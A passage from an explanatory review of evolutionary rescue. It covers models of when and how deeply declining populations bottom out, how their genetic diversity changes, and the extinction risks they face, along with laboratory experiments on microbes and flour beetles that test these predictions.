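The equations work best when a single mutant lineage saves the population. Azevedo and Olofsson calculated that a rescued population in the bladder infection example has 1.1 successful mutants on average. If u is ten times as high and s is 0.1, the average is 15.6. In that case, the trough would come at about generation 76, with 5,200 individuals, according to Orr and Unckless's formula, but at about generation 50, with 6,700, according to Azevedo and Olofsson's equation for average size.

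The error arises because the simpler formula uses the expected number of successful mutants as the probability of rescue. It divides the average number of mutants across all populations by this value to estimate the number in rescued populations. This works when the expected number is 0.2, but when it is above 15, the probability of rescue is about 1, so dividing by more than 15 gives far too few mutants.

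The formula also fails when the stress and the advantage are both large, because it treats the mutant's growth rate as s − r. A mutant with r = 0.09 and s = 0.1 has an absolute fitness of 0.91 × 1.1, or 1.001. It grows by 0.1% a generation instead of the 1% given by s − r, so recovery takes far longer than the formula predicts.

Foo and Leder (2013), in *Dynamics of cancer recurrence*, studied the timing of the turn when many mutants succeed. They modelled a tumour under treatment and defined its turnaround time as the moment when that tumour is smallest, so their result describes single tumours and not just an average. They considered ever larger tumours in which the mutation rate falls, but not fast enough to stop the number of resistant mutants from growing. Differences between lineages then largely cancel out. In the notation used here, the turn comes at about

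t = ln[rs/((s − r)u)]/s.

The starting size N0 no longer appears in the formula because a tumour twice as large produces twice as many successful mutants. Both curves double, so the trough comes at the same time and at the same fraction of the starting size. With r = 0.01, s = 0.02 and u at 1 in 100,000, the trough comes at generation 380, at 4.5% of the starting size, whether the population began with ten million cells or a billion. Foo and Leder's formula and Orr and Unckless's formula for new mutation give the same time when the expected number of successful mutants is exactly one. When the expected number is larger, the turn comes earlier than Orr and Unckless's formula predicts.

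Foo and Leder also expressed the time of the turn as a fraction of the time the drug-sensitive cells take to die out. A doctor who sees a tumour start to regrow can use this fraction to estimate when the last sensitive cell will die, which is hard to observe directly. Foo and Leder applied this to a non-small-cell lung cancer with a billion sensitive cells, using growth rates from laboratory cell lines exposed to the drug erlotinib. Higher doses moved the turn closer to the extinction of the sensitive cells, but even at the highest dose the tumour usually started to regrow well before the last of them died.

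In some bacteria, the depth of the trough also depends on how many copies of a gene each cell carries. A cell may have dozens of copies of the same plasmid, a small DNA molecule separate from the chromosome. Dewan and Uecker (2025), in *Evolutionary rescue of bacterial populations by heterozygosity on multicopy plasmids*, modelled bacteria that need two versions of a plasmid to survive. For example, if two antibiotics are present, the original version might protect against one and a mutated version against the other. A dividing cell shares its plasmids at random between its daughters, and a daughter that receives only one version belongs to a type that declines.

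In Dewan and Uecker's simulations, populations with more plasmid copies per cell turned earlier, had more individuals left at the trough and regrew faster. Extra copies provide more targets for mutation and make a daughter cell less likely to lose one of the versions. In the simplest form of the model, rescue is possible only if cells with both versions have a growth rate above 2/(2n − 3) per average cell lifetime, where n is the number of copies. This threshold is 2 for cells with two copies and about 0.12 for cells with ten. If the cells' own growth rate is 1, their lineage grows at only 0.2 with three copies, because so many daughter cells lose a version, but at about 0.8 with ten. The simulations plotted only 20 populations for each copy number, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

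### What the trough does to genetic diversity

A shrinking population loses genetic variants by chance, a process called drift. Orr and Unckless expect rescue by new mutation to remove more diversity than rescue by standing variation, because the population falls lower. Drift alone may not remove much. In the standard theory, a population of N individuals, each carrying one copy of every gene, loses about 1/N of its diversity each generation. For r = 0.01 and s = 0.02, the loss over the average curves adds up to about 25% with new mutation and 18% with standing variation, counted from the start of the stress until the population regains its original size. Populations that fall further than average lose more.

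These figures apply to genes that sexual reproduction shuffles freely with the rescue gene. In bacteria that reproduce only by dividing, the number of successful mutants matters much more for diversity than the depth of the trough. If every survivor descends from a single cell, the rest of the population's earlier diversity is gone whether the trough was at 500 or 5,000. Geneticists call this a hard sweep. In a soft sweep, several mutants of separate origin spread together, and each preserves part of the earlier diversity.

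Wilson, Pennings and Petrov (2017), in *Soft Selective Sweeps in Evolutionary Rescue*, showed that soft sweeps are common when rescue is likely. If mutants succeed independently and the probability of rescue is P, the share of rescues that involve more than one new mutant is

1 + [(1 − P)/P] × ln(1 − P).

This predicts that soft sweeps make up about 10% of rescues when P is 18%, 31% when P is 50% and 74% when P is 90%. Wilson and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each of many combinations of values, and the results agreed well with their theory when mutations were frequent. When mutations were rare and the decline was slow, soft sweeps were less common than predicted because the first successful lineage could grow large enough to crowd out a second. Uecker and colleagues, who cite this work and a 2020 study by Osmond and Coop, also conclude that higher mutation rates and more standing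 variation make several lineages more likely to contribute.

Wilson and colleagues use this result to question the simple link between a deep trough and low diversity. A mutation that was very harmful before the stress may exist in only one or two copies when the stress begins, while several more copies arise and succeed during the decline. Rescue by new mutation could then preserve more diversity than rescue by standing variation, even though its trough is deeper on average. This objection seems right for an asexual population, because the number of founders limits how much of the old diversity can survive. With free recombination, the depth of the trough still matters for most of the genome.

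If soft sweeps are a sign that rescue was likely, genetic samples could help doctors judge a treatment after it has failed. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2016 HIV study in which Feder and colleagues found that resistance to more effective drugs tended to spread through harder sweeps. In the simulations, though, samples of two individuals reflected the probability of rescue much less well than samples of 100. In an asexual population, drift eventually removes all but one lineage, so a late sample can make a soft sweep look hard. A severe trough may also hide a hard sweep by reducing diversity across the whole genome, so the region around the rescue gene no longer stands out.

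The decline also affects mutations that do not change fitness. Bonnet and Leman (2023), in *Site frequency spectrum of a rescued population under rare resistant mutations*, calculated how many such mutations a rescued tumour should contain and how many cells should share each one. Mutations shared by a large part of the tumour include some that arose in drug-sensitive cells before one of their descendants became resistant. The sensitive ancestors of resistant cells had divided about twice as often as their ordinary division rate would suggest, because lineages that divide more have more chances to produce a resistant cell and so are overrepresented among those that survive.

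Nearly all mutations found in only a few cells arose after resistance did. The waiting time for resistance reduces their expected number by r/s, the same factor that appears in Orr and Unckless's curve for new mutation, but it doesn't change the proportions found in one cell, two cells, three cells and so on. Those proportions would be the same in a tumour that had grown from resistant cells without ever shrinking, so any sign of the tumour's decline in the proportions would have to come from more widely shared mutations.

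## Is the lowest point really where chance decides?

The trough, when a rescued population is smallest, is the most dangerous moment for some populations, particularly those that adapt through many genes at once and fall to a handful of individuals. Small populations die out by chance more easily than large ones, and Gomulkiewicz and Houle (2009), in *Demographic and Genetic Constraints on Evolution*, warn that even a population capable of growth may readily go extinct if its numbers ever become small. Writers on evolutionary rescue often treat the trough as the most dangerous moment in general, but this is mostly wrong for the bladder infection, where survival depends on one rare mutant. There, chance matters almost entirely while the mutant has only a few copies, which is usually well before the trough.

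### When the whole population adapts together

The best-known model with a dangerous trough comes from Gomulkiewicz and Holt's 1995 paper *When does Evolution by Natural Selection Prevent Extinction?* The model follows a trait that many genes influence, such as heat tolerance. Individuals vary around the population's average, and those closest to an optimum value survive best. A sudden environmental change moves the optimum, leaving most individuals poorly adapted, and the population shrinks. In each generation, the survivors are on average closer to the new optimum than those that died, and their offspring inherit part of the difference.

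Peniston, Barfield and colleagues (2020), in *Environmental fluctuations can promote evolutionary rescue in high-extinction-risk scenarios*, restate the model. In slightly simplified notation, its equations are

d(t) = d0 × k^t, where k = 1 − G/(ω² + P),

W(t) = Wmax × exp[−d(t)²/(2(ω² + P))],

N(t + 1) = N(t) × W(t).

d is the distance between the average trait value and the optimum, and W is the population's average absolute fitness, which reaches Wmax when d is zero. P is the variance of the trait, and G is the part of that variance that natural selection can act on. A larger ω² means survival declines more slowly with distance from the optimum.

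In their main example, Peniston and colleagues set ω² = 10, P = 1 and G = 0.5, so each generation closes about 4.5% of the remaining distance. Wmax is about 1.14 and the population starts at 10,000. The table shows the equations' results for two sizes of environmental change, measured in standard deviations of the trait.

| Generation | Fitness, shift of 3.8 | Population, shift of 3.8 | Fitness, shift of 4.3 | Population, shift of 4.3 |
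|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.59 | 10,000 | 0.49 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 1,256 | 0.67 | 581 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 438 | 0.82 | 125 |
| 15 | 0.97 | 291 | 0.93 | 61 |
| 20 | 1.03 | 289 | 1.00 | 50 |
| 30 | 1.10 | 553 | 1.09 | 79 |
| 40 | 1.13 | 1,616 | 1.12 | 214 |

Both populations recover in the equations because their numbers can shrink indefinitely without reaching zero. Gomulkiewicz and Holt therefore chose a critical size and assumed that a population below it would probably die out. Peniston and colleagues set it at 100. After the milder shift, the population bottoms out at about 280 and survives. After the harsher one, it falls below 100 in generation 12 and would not climb back to 100 until generation 33, so it counts as extinct.

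Small differences in the starting conditions have large effects on the population size at the trough. The harsher shift is only 13% larger than the milder one, but it leaves less than a fifth as many individuals at the trough. If the trait were half as heritable, the milder shift would reduce the population to about 9 individuals instead of 280. The timing of the trough does not depend on the starting population size, because populations with the same genetics adapt at the same pace. A population that starts ten times as large has ten times as many individuals at every point.

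The result also depends on the critical size, which represents several risks the equations omit. Gomulkiewicz and Houle list demographic stochasticity, inbreeding and Allee effects, in which individuals do worse when too few others are around. The right critical size depends on which of these risks matter. *Predicting the contribution of single trait evolution to rescuing a plant population* (2025) uses a critical size of 2 because its plants cannot fertilise themselves. *Evolutionary rescue in resistance to pesticides* (2024) suggests that populations above about 1,000 are extremely unlikely to die out from demographic stochasticity, but does not treat 1,000 as a hard threshold.

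Chance variation in births and deaths (demographic stochasticity) would not by itself justify a critical size of 100 in the example. Suppose the number of surviving offspring per individual follows a Poisson distribution whose mean is the average fitness given by the equations for the harsher shift. Branching process theory gives a population of 10,000 only about a 1.4% chance of extinction, although it falls to about 50 and spends 21 generations below 100. A population of 1,000 under the same shift would fall to about 5 and have a 65% chance of extinction. This calculation understates the danger because it assumes that adaptation follows the equations however small the population gets. But it suggests that demographic stochasticity becomes a serious threat when the low point is around 5 rather than 50.

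The plant study falls between these two cases. It modelled a population of 200 plants whose average fitness had dropped to 0.88 because of earlier snowmelt. Without evolution, fewer than two plants remained by the 38th generation. With the strongest selection the researchers had observed on specific leaf area (leaf area divided by dry mass), the population fell to about 20 and then recovered. When they added demographic stochasticity, 4 of 10 simulated populations died out. Ten runs are too few for a precise estimate, but a population that fell to about 20 was clearly at risk of extinction.

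Barfield and Holt (2016), in *Evolutionary rescue in novel environments*, simulated every individual in populations that adapt through many genes, and recorded when each population went extinct. No population died out in the first few generations, while numbers were still high. More than half of the extinctions occurred by generation 15 and more than 90% by generation 23, and none occurred after generation 120. Extinctions therefore clustered in the period of low numbers, as the common claim predicts.

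Barfield and Holt's simulations also showed that much of the outcome depends on the population's genetic makeup before it starts to shrink. They created 100 starting populations under identical rules, then ran each one through the same environmental change 100 times. Populations survived in 44% of all runs, but one starting population survived 98% of the time and another only 3%. Differences in genetic variance at the start accounted for about half of the variation in these survival rates. A measure that combined the starting average with the spread accounted for 68%, probably because the individuals best suited to the new conditions matter most. Many of the populations that died out when they were small therefore had poor prospects from the first generation.

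### When one rare mutant saves the population

In the bladder infection, no average trait shifts towards safety. The wild-type cells decline by 1% every generation, and the population survives only if a resistant lineage establishes. Orr and Unckless showed in 2008 that, among populations rescued by new mutation, the successful mutation arises at time t with probability density r × e^(−rt), which falls at the wild type's rate of decline, r.

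With N0 = 10,000, r = 0.01 and s = 0.02, this formula implies that half of the successful mutations arise before generation 69, when about 5,000 wild-type individuals remain, and that 95% arise before generation 300, when the average rescued population reaches its trough.

Most of the danger to a new mutant comes early. About 83% of lineages that start from one mutant die out within ten generations, and only one or two in 1,000 are lost after generation 265, the average turning point when mutants are present from the start. *Evolution and the duration of a doomed population* (Gomulkiewicz, Krone and Remien, 2017) gives a formula for how long a lineage lasts if it eventually dies out. For a lineage that starts from a single mutant, this is about nine generations at 1% growth per generation and about seven at 2%. Faster-growing lineages die out less often, but those that do die out sooner,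 because only a rapid run of bad luck can overcome their tendency to grow.

By the trough, there are enough mutants that they are unlikely to all die out by chance. The population at the trough averages 1,000 individuals, including about 500 mutants, each with a 2% chance of founding a lasting lineage. The probability that all 500 fail is about e^(−10), or 1 in 22,000. With 50 mutants it would be e^(−1), or 37%. These figures come from the formulas, not simulations. The average of 500 also includes only populations that survive, so 1 in 22,000 is the risk for any population with 500 such mutants, however it got there.

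Even when a group of this size dies out, it rarely does so at the trough. According to the formula from Gomulkiewicz and colleagues, a group of 50 mutants that eventually dies out lasts about 117 generations on average, and a group of 500 lasts nearly 300. The few populations that lose their mutants after the turn would usually lose them through bad luck over many generations.

Some populations are less safe than the average. About one rescued population in ten falls below roughly 220 individuals at its lowest point, with about 110 mutants, which have about an 11% chance of dying out. The risk is also higher if offspring number varies more than in a Poisson distribution. At five times the variance of a Poisson distribution, for example because a few individuals leave most of the offspring, even 500 mutants have a 14% chance of dying out.

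Total population size is a poor measure of the risk of losing all the mutants, because the wild-type individuals at the trough can do little to save the population. The risk depends on the number of mutants multiplied by their growth rate. With s = 0.02, the average trough after new mutation is about 450 individuals whether r is 0.015 or 0.018, but the chance of losing all the mutants from that point is about 4% in the first case and about 20% in the second. The second population has more mutants, but they grow less than half as fast.

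Populations that go extinct in this model usually have no trough, because their numbers never start to rise. At generation 300, a bladder infection without an established mutant still has about 500 wild-type cells, and the probability that it has already died out is only about 3 in 100,000. But its chance of being rescued by a later mutation has fallen from 18% at the start to about 1%. On average, it takes about 590 generations to disappear. Its extinction is therefore nearly certain long before it happens, and rescued populations reach their trough between these two times. Gomulkiewicz and colleagues also found that new mutations that fail to save a population do little to delay its extinction.

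Which model fits depends partly on how severe the stress is. In *Polygenic and monogenic adaptation drive evolutionary rescue at different magnitudes of environmental change*, Bellagio and Exposito-Alonso (2026) used genetic data from the small plant *Arabidopsis thaliana* to simulate more than 40,000 populations, with 1 to 1,000 genes contributing to the trait. After small and moderate changes, populations with many contributing genes survived more often. After extreme changes, when only 1% to 9% of populations survived, those with few genes did better, because an occasional plant happened to carry a combination of variants suited to the new conditions. The simulations lasted only ten generations and allowed no new mutations, so they are a better guide to quick rescue from standing variation than to the slow rescue in the bladder infection. They suggest that a moderate shock is more likely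 to produce the many-gene trough, while an extreme one is more likely to make survival depend on chance in a few individuals.

### Populations whose members need one another

The conclusion that 500 mutants are safe assumes that each would do equally well alone. Goldberg and Friedman (2021), in *Positive interactions within and between populations decrease the likelihood of evolutionary rescue*, modelled populations in which this is false. One example is bacteria that break down an antibiotic together, since a few cells cannot clear enough of the drug to protect themselves. In the model, growth slows abruptly when the total population falls below a critical size. Mutants can withstand the new stress above that size, but below it they decline like the rest of the population.

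A mutant then has to arise early enough to multiply before the wild type's decline takes the population below the critical size. Goldberg and Friedman call the period in which this is possible the rescue time window. They estimate its length as the time the wild type takes to fall to the critical size, minus the time the mutants take to grow sufficiently. If "sufficiently" means reaching the critical size themselves, the window in the bladder infection would be

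ln(N0/Nc)/r − ln(Nc)/(s − r),

where Nc is the critical size. This gives about 320 generations for a critical size of 20, about 140 for 50 and zero for 100. A window of 140 generations would still include three quarters of all new mutations, because most arise early. At a critical size of 100 it would include none, and a higher mutation rate would not help.

This estimate is too pessimistic for lineages with a lucky start. Goldberg and Friedman's model includes chance only in the timing of mutations, so each mutant lineage grows smoothly from one copy. If the model included early luck, rescue in the bladder infection would still be possible at a critical size of 500. The depth of the trough would then directly determine which populations survive. The third of rescued populations that fall below 500 would die instead, and the chance of rescue would drop from 18% to about 12%.

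Cooperation reduced the probability of rescue in the simulations, even when it made the population grow faster. When the critical size was large, cooperating populations had to grow up to twice as fast as independent ones to have the same chance. Two species that depend on each other did worse still, because both had to adapt. If each had an independent 10% chance of adapting, the chance that both would adapt would be 1%. Competition for food or space made rescue harder, because the first species to adapt crowded out its partner, which then fell below the critical size sooner.

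Cheaters, which benefit from cooperation without contributing to it, almost eliminated rescue. They kept the number of cooperators close to the critical size even before the stress began, so a cooperating mutant had almost no time to spread. If cheaters also adapted, they outcompeted the adapted cooperators and both died out. Rescue happened only when cooperators had an extreme growth advantage at low numbers.

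### Crowding and the extinction vortex

A small population can also lose the genetic variation it needs to adapt. This slows its recovery, so it stays small and loses still more variation. In 1986, the conservation biologists Michael Gilpin and Michael Soulé named this kind of feedback the extinction vortex.

Barfield and Holt modified Gomulkiewicz and Holt's model by making heritability fall with population size. A population that started with 1,000 individuals recovered, while one that started with 700 under the same conditions declined towards zero. With constant heritability, both would eventually have recovered. In their individual-based simulations, however, heritability followed population size less closely. When heritability started low, it rose as numbers fell, because rare genes that suited the new conditions were becoming common. It began to drop only near the trough, and fell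 below its starting level in populations that stayed small and died out. A trough may therefore do little genetic harm unless it lasts a long time, in which case it can be fatal.

Nordstrom, Hufbauer and colleagues (2023), in *How density dependence, genetic erosion and the extinction vortex impact evolutionary rescue*, modelled the loss of variation together with density dependence, in which crowding reduces reproduction. They simulated populations of 100 and 20 individuals with high or low genetic diversity. The environmental change reduced average fitness to about 0.65 before any effect of crowding. Under one of the paper's two definitions, a population was rescued if its members were expected to more than replace themselves for three generations in a row. The table shows the share of the 1,000 populations in each group that met this definition.

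| Starting population | Starting diversity | Rescued, no crowding effect | Rescued, with crowding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | High | 92% | 71% |
| 100 | Low | 69% | 41% |
| 20 | High | 44% | 36% |
| 20 | Low | 24% | 16% |

Crowding harmed the larger populations most, which began closer to the largest size their environment could support. It reduced their average trough by two thirds, compared with one third for the smaller populations. This removed part of the advantage of starting large, so simpler models would overstate that advantage.

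The populations that died out showed signs of a vortex in their last three generations. Their decline accelerated and they lost genetic variation faster. In the generation before extinction, they lost an average of 17% of their remaining variation, and by then adaptation had practically stopped. Small populations in the model suffered because they lost useful gene variants by chance. The model did not include inbreeding depression in the usual sense, where relatives produce weak offspring because harmful hidden genes come together. Inbreeding depression would probably make a deep trough more dangerous than these results suggest.

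Reaching the turn did not guarantee survival either. Among populations of 20 with low diversity and crowding, 39% of those that met the definition of rescue later died out, compared with 4% among populations of 100 with high diversity and no crowding. These results strongly support the common claim for populations of a few dozen sexually reproducing animals or plants. They apply less to microbes, partly because the simulations left out new mutations, which are too rare to matter in populations this small over 50 generations.

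### Bad years and a second stress

Random bad years can push a population below a critical size that it would otherwise have stayed above. Peniston and colleagues tested this by letting the optimum in their model vary from year to year. Variation reduced survival after mild environmental changes, because a run of bad years could make the population crash, but increased it after harsh ones. With the shift of 4.3 in the table above, every population fell below 100 when conditions were constant, but about 20% stayed above 100 when conditions varied and good years tended to follow one another. A run of good years slowed their decline and gave them more time to adapt.

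Average conditions in the first 20 generations predicted with 96% accuracy whether a population would survive. Conditions in generations 21 to 40 predicted it with only 82% accuracy, barely better than the 80% from always guessing extinction. Under constant conditions, the population reaches its lowest point at about generation 20, so the decisive years were mostly those during the decline. Good early years left the population larger and better adapted at its lowest point.

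Peniston and colleagues found a similar pattern when rescue depended on a single mutation. Variation in birth rates increased the average number of births before extinction, which gave a rescue mutation more chances to arise. This variation had little effect on whether a mutant's lineage survived, because survival depended mostly on the first few generations, too short a time for a long run of good or bad years. Variation therefore helped populations with a low mutation rate but harmed those with a high one, which would probably have survived under constant conditions.

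These effects were small compared with those of the initial shock and the starting population. They could also differ in species that adjust to each year's conditions. *Predicting evolutionary rescue via evolving plasticity in stochastic environments* (2016) modelled populations in which plasticity evolves, and found that rescue required fluctuations to be predictable enough. When conditions are hard to predict, an individual may adjust to the wrong ones.

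A second stress can make a safe trough dangerous by killing mutants or slowing their growth. The formulas used by Gomulkiewicz and colleagues apply to this case because they depend only on the numbers and growth rates that remain after a sudden change. If a bad season kills half of the 500 mutants at the average trough, the risk of losing the rest rises from 1 in 22,000 to about 0.7%. Halving the mutants' growth rate without killing any has the same effect. If the season kills nine in ten, the risk is 37%. If the new stress reduces the mutants' absolute fitness below 1, they will decline however many there are, and the population will need a second rescue.

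## What have experiments measured?

Laboratory experiments support the main predictions about the probability of rescue, sometimes with close numerical agreement. They provide much less information about how low a population falls and when it starts to recover. A single population either survives or goes extinct, so researchers estimate the probability by exposing many similar populations to the same stress and counting the survivors. Most experiments use microbes, which can pass through dozens of generations in a few weeks.

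### Population size

In 2009, Bell and Andrew Gonzalez exposed hundreds of yeast populations of different sizes to salt concentrations that normally kill yeast. They used a liquid-handling robot, and Chevin and Bridle credit the large number of replicates for the accuracy of the results. Some populations fell and then recovered along a U-shaped curve within 25 generations. Larger populations survived more often. All the populations came from one founding population that contained a few salt-resistant cells, and a larger sample was more likely to include one.

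Bell and Gonzalez used the two-curve model to infer p0, the starting frequency of resistant cells, from their population counts. They estimated p0 separately by spreading cells on plates and counting the colonies. According to Uecker and colleagues, the two estimates were consistent, and the model correctly predicted that rescue would become unlikely when N0p0, the expected number of resistant cells at the start, fell below about 1.

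The chance of rescue rises gradually around this threshold. If every resistant cell succeeds, the exponential formula gives a chance of about 10% when N0p0 is 0.1, 63% when it is 1 and 95% when it is 3. A population must therefore be thirty times larger to go from probable extinction to probable survival, a change that looks abrupt only because microbial populations vary so widely in size.

The prediction also assumed that every resistant cell establishes, whereas in the theory many die out by chance. Plating can't reveal this loss, because a cell that dies before it forms a colony isn't counted. The yeast experiment therefore supports the predicted number of successful mutants but doesn't test the 2(s − r) rule for establishment. Citing Alexander and MacLean (2020), Uecker and colleagues suggest measuring establishment with seeding experiments, in which researchers put very few cells into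 each of many wells and count the wells where a population grows.

Martin and colleagues later compared the yeast data with the formula over the full range of population sizes. Uecker and colleagues report that survival rose with N0 as the formula predicts. This agreement is good evidence that individuals contribute independently to the chance of rescue, since any process in which each one has a small, separate chance of saving the population produces the same curve. It is weaker evidence about mutation rates or growth rates, because the per capita rate of rescue comes from the survival data themselves. Martin and colleagues proposed more quantitative tests.

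Ramsayer, Kaltz and Hochberg (2013), in *Evolutionary rescue in populations of Pseudomonas fluorescens across an antibiotic gradient*, tested the effect of size in bacteria. They grew populations of 0.4 to 1 billion cells in small wells and 3 to 7.5 billion in large ones, then added one of four doses of the antibiotic streptomycin. After 86 hours, 3 of 47 small populations and 25 of 48 large ones had survived. (The paper gives a total of 29 survivors, one more than these figures add up to.)

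The formula predicts a gap of about this size. The large wells held 7.5 times the volume at a similar density. The 52% survival rate of the large populations implies an average of 0.74 successful lineages in each, and so about 0.1 in each small population. About 9% of the small populations should then survive, or 4 of 47, close to the 3 that did. The agreement is encouraging but imprecise, because 3 survivors in 47 is compatible with a true survival rate from about 1% to 18%.

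### Variation, dose and mutation rate

In another experiment, Ramsayer and colleagues varied genetic diversity without changing population size. They let eight populations evolve for about 100 generations, then pooled them. They started diverse populations from this mixture and each clonal population from a single cell from it. They exposed ten populations of each type to each of three streptomycin doses. Depending on the dose, 60–80% of the diverse populations recovered, compared with 40% of the clonal ones. About 97% of the surviving populations were resistant at the end, while 96% of those that died out were still sensitive when last sampled.

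The size of this difference is harder to explain than its direction. On average, the diverse populations contained more than ten times as many resistant cells as the clonal ones. If those cells had been evenly spread across populations and equally likely to succeed, the formula predicts that a 40% chance of rescue would have risen above 99%. The observed increase was smaller. Uneven numbers are a likely reason, since a few populations with very many resistant cells can raise the average without improving the others' chances. Ramsayer and colleagues could not determine the mechanism.

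The dose made no detectable difference in either experiment, although it varied fourfold in the first and about threefold in the second. Harsher stress is predicted to make rescue less likely, but killing the sensitive cells faster has little effect on the number of resistant lineages if resistant cells are already present and can grow at every dose. With only 10 or 12 populations per dose and type, the experiments could also have missed a modest effect.

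Uecker and colleagues describe clearer evidence of a dose effect from a 2017 study in which Harmand and colleagues exposed *E. coli* to different concentrations of the antibiotic nalidixic acid. They estimated the mutation rate to resistance by taking the negative logarithm of the share of plates with no colonies and dividing it by the number of cells on each plate. This is the rescue formula rearranged, since a plate with a colony is a rescued population. The estimated rate fell steadily as the concentration rose. As the theory predicts, fewer kinds of mutation could save the bacteria from a harsher stress.

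Experiments on mutators, lineages with unusually high mutation rates, mostly support the prediction that more mutation makes rescue more likely. Bell describes a 2015 study by Couce and colleagues in which two mutator strains survived concentrations of the antibiotic cefotaxime that always killed normal *E. coli*. A 2006 experiment by Perron and colleagues on two species of bacteria could not detect an effect on survival, because almost all the normal populations survived too.

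The closest match between a detailed model and an experiment comes from a 2023 study of mutators by Gifford and colleagues. They varied the starting share of mutators in *E. coli* populations and exposed them to one or two antibiotics. They also modelled the same procedure, including its repeated dilutions, with carefully chosen parameter values. Uecker and colleagues call the quantitative agreement impressive. Mutators made resistance to both drugs more common, even in populations that received only one drug. The bacteria also evolved changes in the pumps that expel drugs and further changes in mutation rate, but the model reproduced the results with only mutations in the genes that the drugs target.

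### How fast conditions worsen

Slower change usually makes rescue more likely. The largest test that Bell describes is a 2013 study by Lindsey and colleagues, who exposed more than 1,200 populations of *E. coli* to the antibiotic rifampicin. Very few populations survived a sudden high dose, most survived a slow increase, and an intermediate number survived an increase at a moderate rate.

The bacteria's genes help explain the difference. The survivors of the sudden dose typically had one mutation that conferred strong resistance. Under a slow increase, resistance usually required two or more mutations. The first mutation protected cells at low doses and spread, and later mutations extended that protection to higher doses. Lindsey and colleagues reconstructed the combinations and found that some highly resistant types could evolve only if the mutations arose in a particular order. A sudden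 dose would kill the intermediate types before they could acquire the next mutation.

Slow change sometimes hinders adaptation, as it did in a 2018 experiment by Guzella and colleagues that Uecker and colleagues cite. The population already contained types suited to severe stress, but they disappeared during the long period of mild stress, when they had no advantage.

Movement between populations can have a similar effect to gradual change, because it lets organisms adapt to mild stress in one place and then spread to a harsher one. In 2011, Bell and Gonzalez arranged yeast populations along a salt gradient. When they moved 5% of each population at every growth cycle, rescue at the edge of the yeast's range was about twice as frequent as when the populations were isolated.

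### A sign of rescue before the turn

Populations that will recover can start to decline more slowly than the others well before their numbers rise. In their experiment on diversity, Ramsayer and colleagues found this difference among only the diverse populations within the first 22 hours, when every population was still shrinking. In the experiment on size, they found it among the large populations during the second day, especially at higher doses.

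The two-curve model predicts this slowing. The growth rate of the whole population is the average of the wild type's and the mutants' growth rates, weighted by their numbers. In the bladder infection example, the total falls by 1% a generation at first, by 0.96% at generation 100 and by 0.76% at generation 200, and stops falling at about generation 300. The slowing is too small to notice for much of the decline.

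Ramsayer and colleagues confirmed the cause of recovery by counting resistant cells. They detected these cells by 48 hours in the large populations that recovered, but found none in populations that died out. Across 26 populations, the change in density during the second day had a correlation of 0.46 with the frequency of resistant cells at the end of that day, so this frequency accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in the rate of decline.

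Without such counts, a slowing decline is weak evidence of rescue. Ramsayer and colleagues note that death rates often fall over time in standard antibiotic tests, which need not mean that the survivors have heritable resistance. Some cells tolerate a drug temporarily without genetic change. The difference between recovering and doomed populations is also between group averages, so it is unclear how reliably the rate of decline would predict the fate of a single population.

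The diversity experiment also provides evidence on whether chance extinction occurs at the trough. The populations that recovered began to grow after 20 to 30 hours. The others became undetectable between hours 30 and 53 and were counted as extinct, though up to about 300 cells could have remained in each. The populations that died out were therefore still present when the others began to grow, and nearly all of them still lacked resistance when last sampled. This fits the single-mutant model, in which a population without a successful mutant is doomed long before its last member dies.

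### Small populations of animals

Researchers can use flour beetles to test rescue in small, sexually reproducing populations. Beetles adapted to wheat flour decline on corn flour. Bell describes experiments by Agashe and colleagues in which populations founded from a single strain eventually died out. Populations founded from several strains often followed a U-shaped curve, and the more diverse mixtures survived more often.

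In *Population demographic history and evolutionary rescue* (2023), Olazcuaga, Lincke and colleagues tested whether an earlier crash makes later rescue less likely. They reduced some populations to two beetles for one generation and six for the next, and others to two beetles for two consecutive generations. In the standard theory they used, a population of N beetles loses 1/(2N) of its remaining genetic diversity each generation, so these crashes removed about 31% and 44% of the original diversity, respectively. The populations then had six generations on good food to recover their numbers.

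Every population had 100 beetles when the stress began, so a count at that point would not have revealed the differences in extinction risk. Over six generations on corn flour, more than 20% of the 57 populations that had crashed earlier died out. None of the 23 populations without an earlier crash did, though that result is still compatible with a true risk of up to about 12%. Among the survivors, those without a crash had also improved their growth rate the most. Because a crash both removes useful gene variants and forces relatives to mate, the experiment doesn't show which did more harm.

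In *The power of evolutionary rescue is constrained by genetic load*, Stewart, Morris and colleagues (2017) compared beetle populations that could evolve with populations that could not. They started each population with 10 or 40 individuals on unfamiliar food. To keep the control populations from evolving, they replaced every beetle each generation with one from a large stock kept on wheat flour. The replacements had spent one generation on the new food, so that their parents' diet would not distort the comparison.

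The populations that could evolve died out less often and were larger for the first four or five generations. They then declined, and by generation 8 most were about the same size as the controls and grew at about the same rate. Stewart and colleagues suspected that harmful gene variants had become common by chance in each small population. To test this, they mated beetles from separate populations, which restored performance. Beetles carry two copies of most genes, so a working copy from another population can hide the effect of a harmful one.

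If Stewart and colleagues had stopped at generation 5, their experiment would have looked like a simple success for evolutionary rescue. Their results support the concern Nordstrom and colleagues raised from simulations, that small populations can seem to recover but later die out. They also show the effect of inbreeding, which those simulations omitted. The problem should be much less serious in large populations of bacteria, where natural selection is more effective and most harmful mutations are not masked by a second copy of the gene.

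### Partners that depend on each other

Goldberg and Friedman's model predicts that rescue is especially difficult for organisms that need one another, because both partners have to adapt. *Mutualism breakdown underpins evolutionary rescue in an obligate cross-feeding bacterial consortium* (Melero-Jiménez, Sorokin and colleagues, 2025) studied this with two strains of *E. coli*, each of which supplied an amino acid that the other needed but could not make. The researchers exposed 48 mixed populations to salt and another 48 to the toxic chemical p-nitrophenol for 20 rounds of growth and dilution.

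Rescue was common. After falling steeply, 37 of the populations under salt and 41 of those under p-nitrophenol recovered along a U-shaped curve. But the same strain was the only survivor in every recovered population. It had evolved another way to make its missing amino acid, so it no longer needed its partner.

Dependence did make the bacteria more vulnerable, since a self-sufficient strain was less affected by the same conditions and did not decline towards extinction. But the model's assumption that the partners would remain dependent was wrong, at least in this case. Independence seems to have evolved easily here. The researchers sequenced 15 populations after exposure to salt. Of these, 14 had a mutation in one of three genes involved in making amino acids, and none had mutations in more than one of these genes. Rescue could be much rarer where independence requires several mutations.

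### What remains untested

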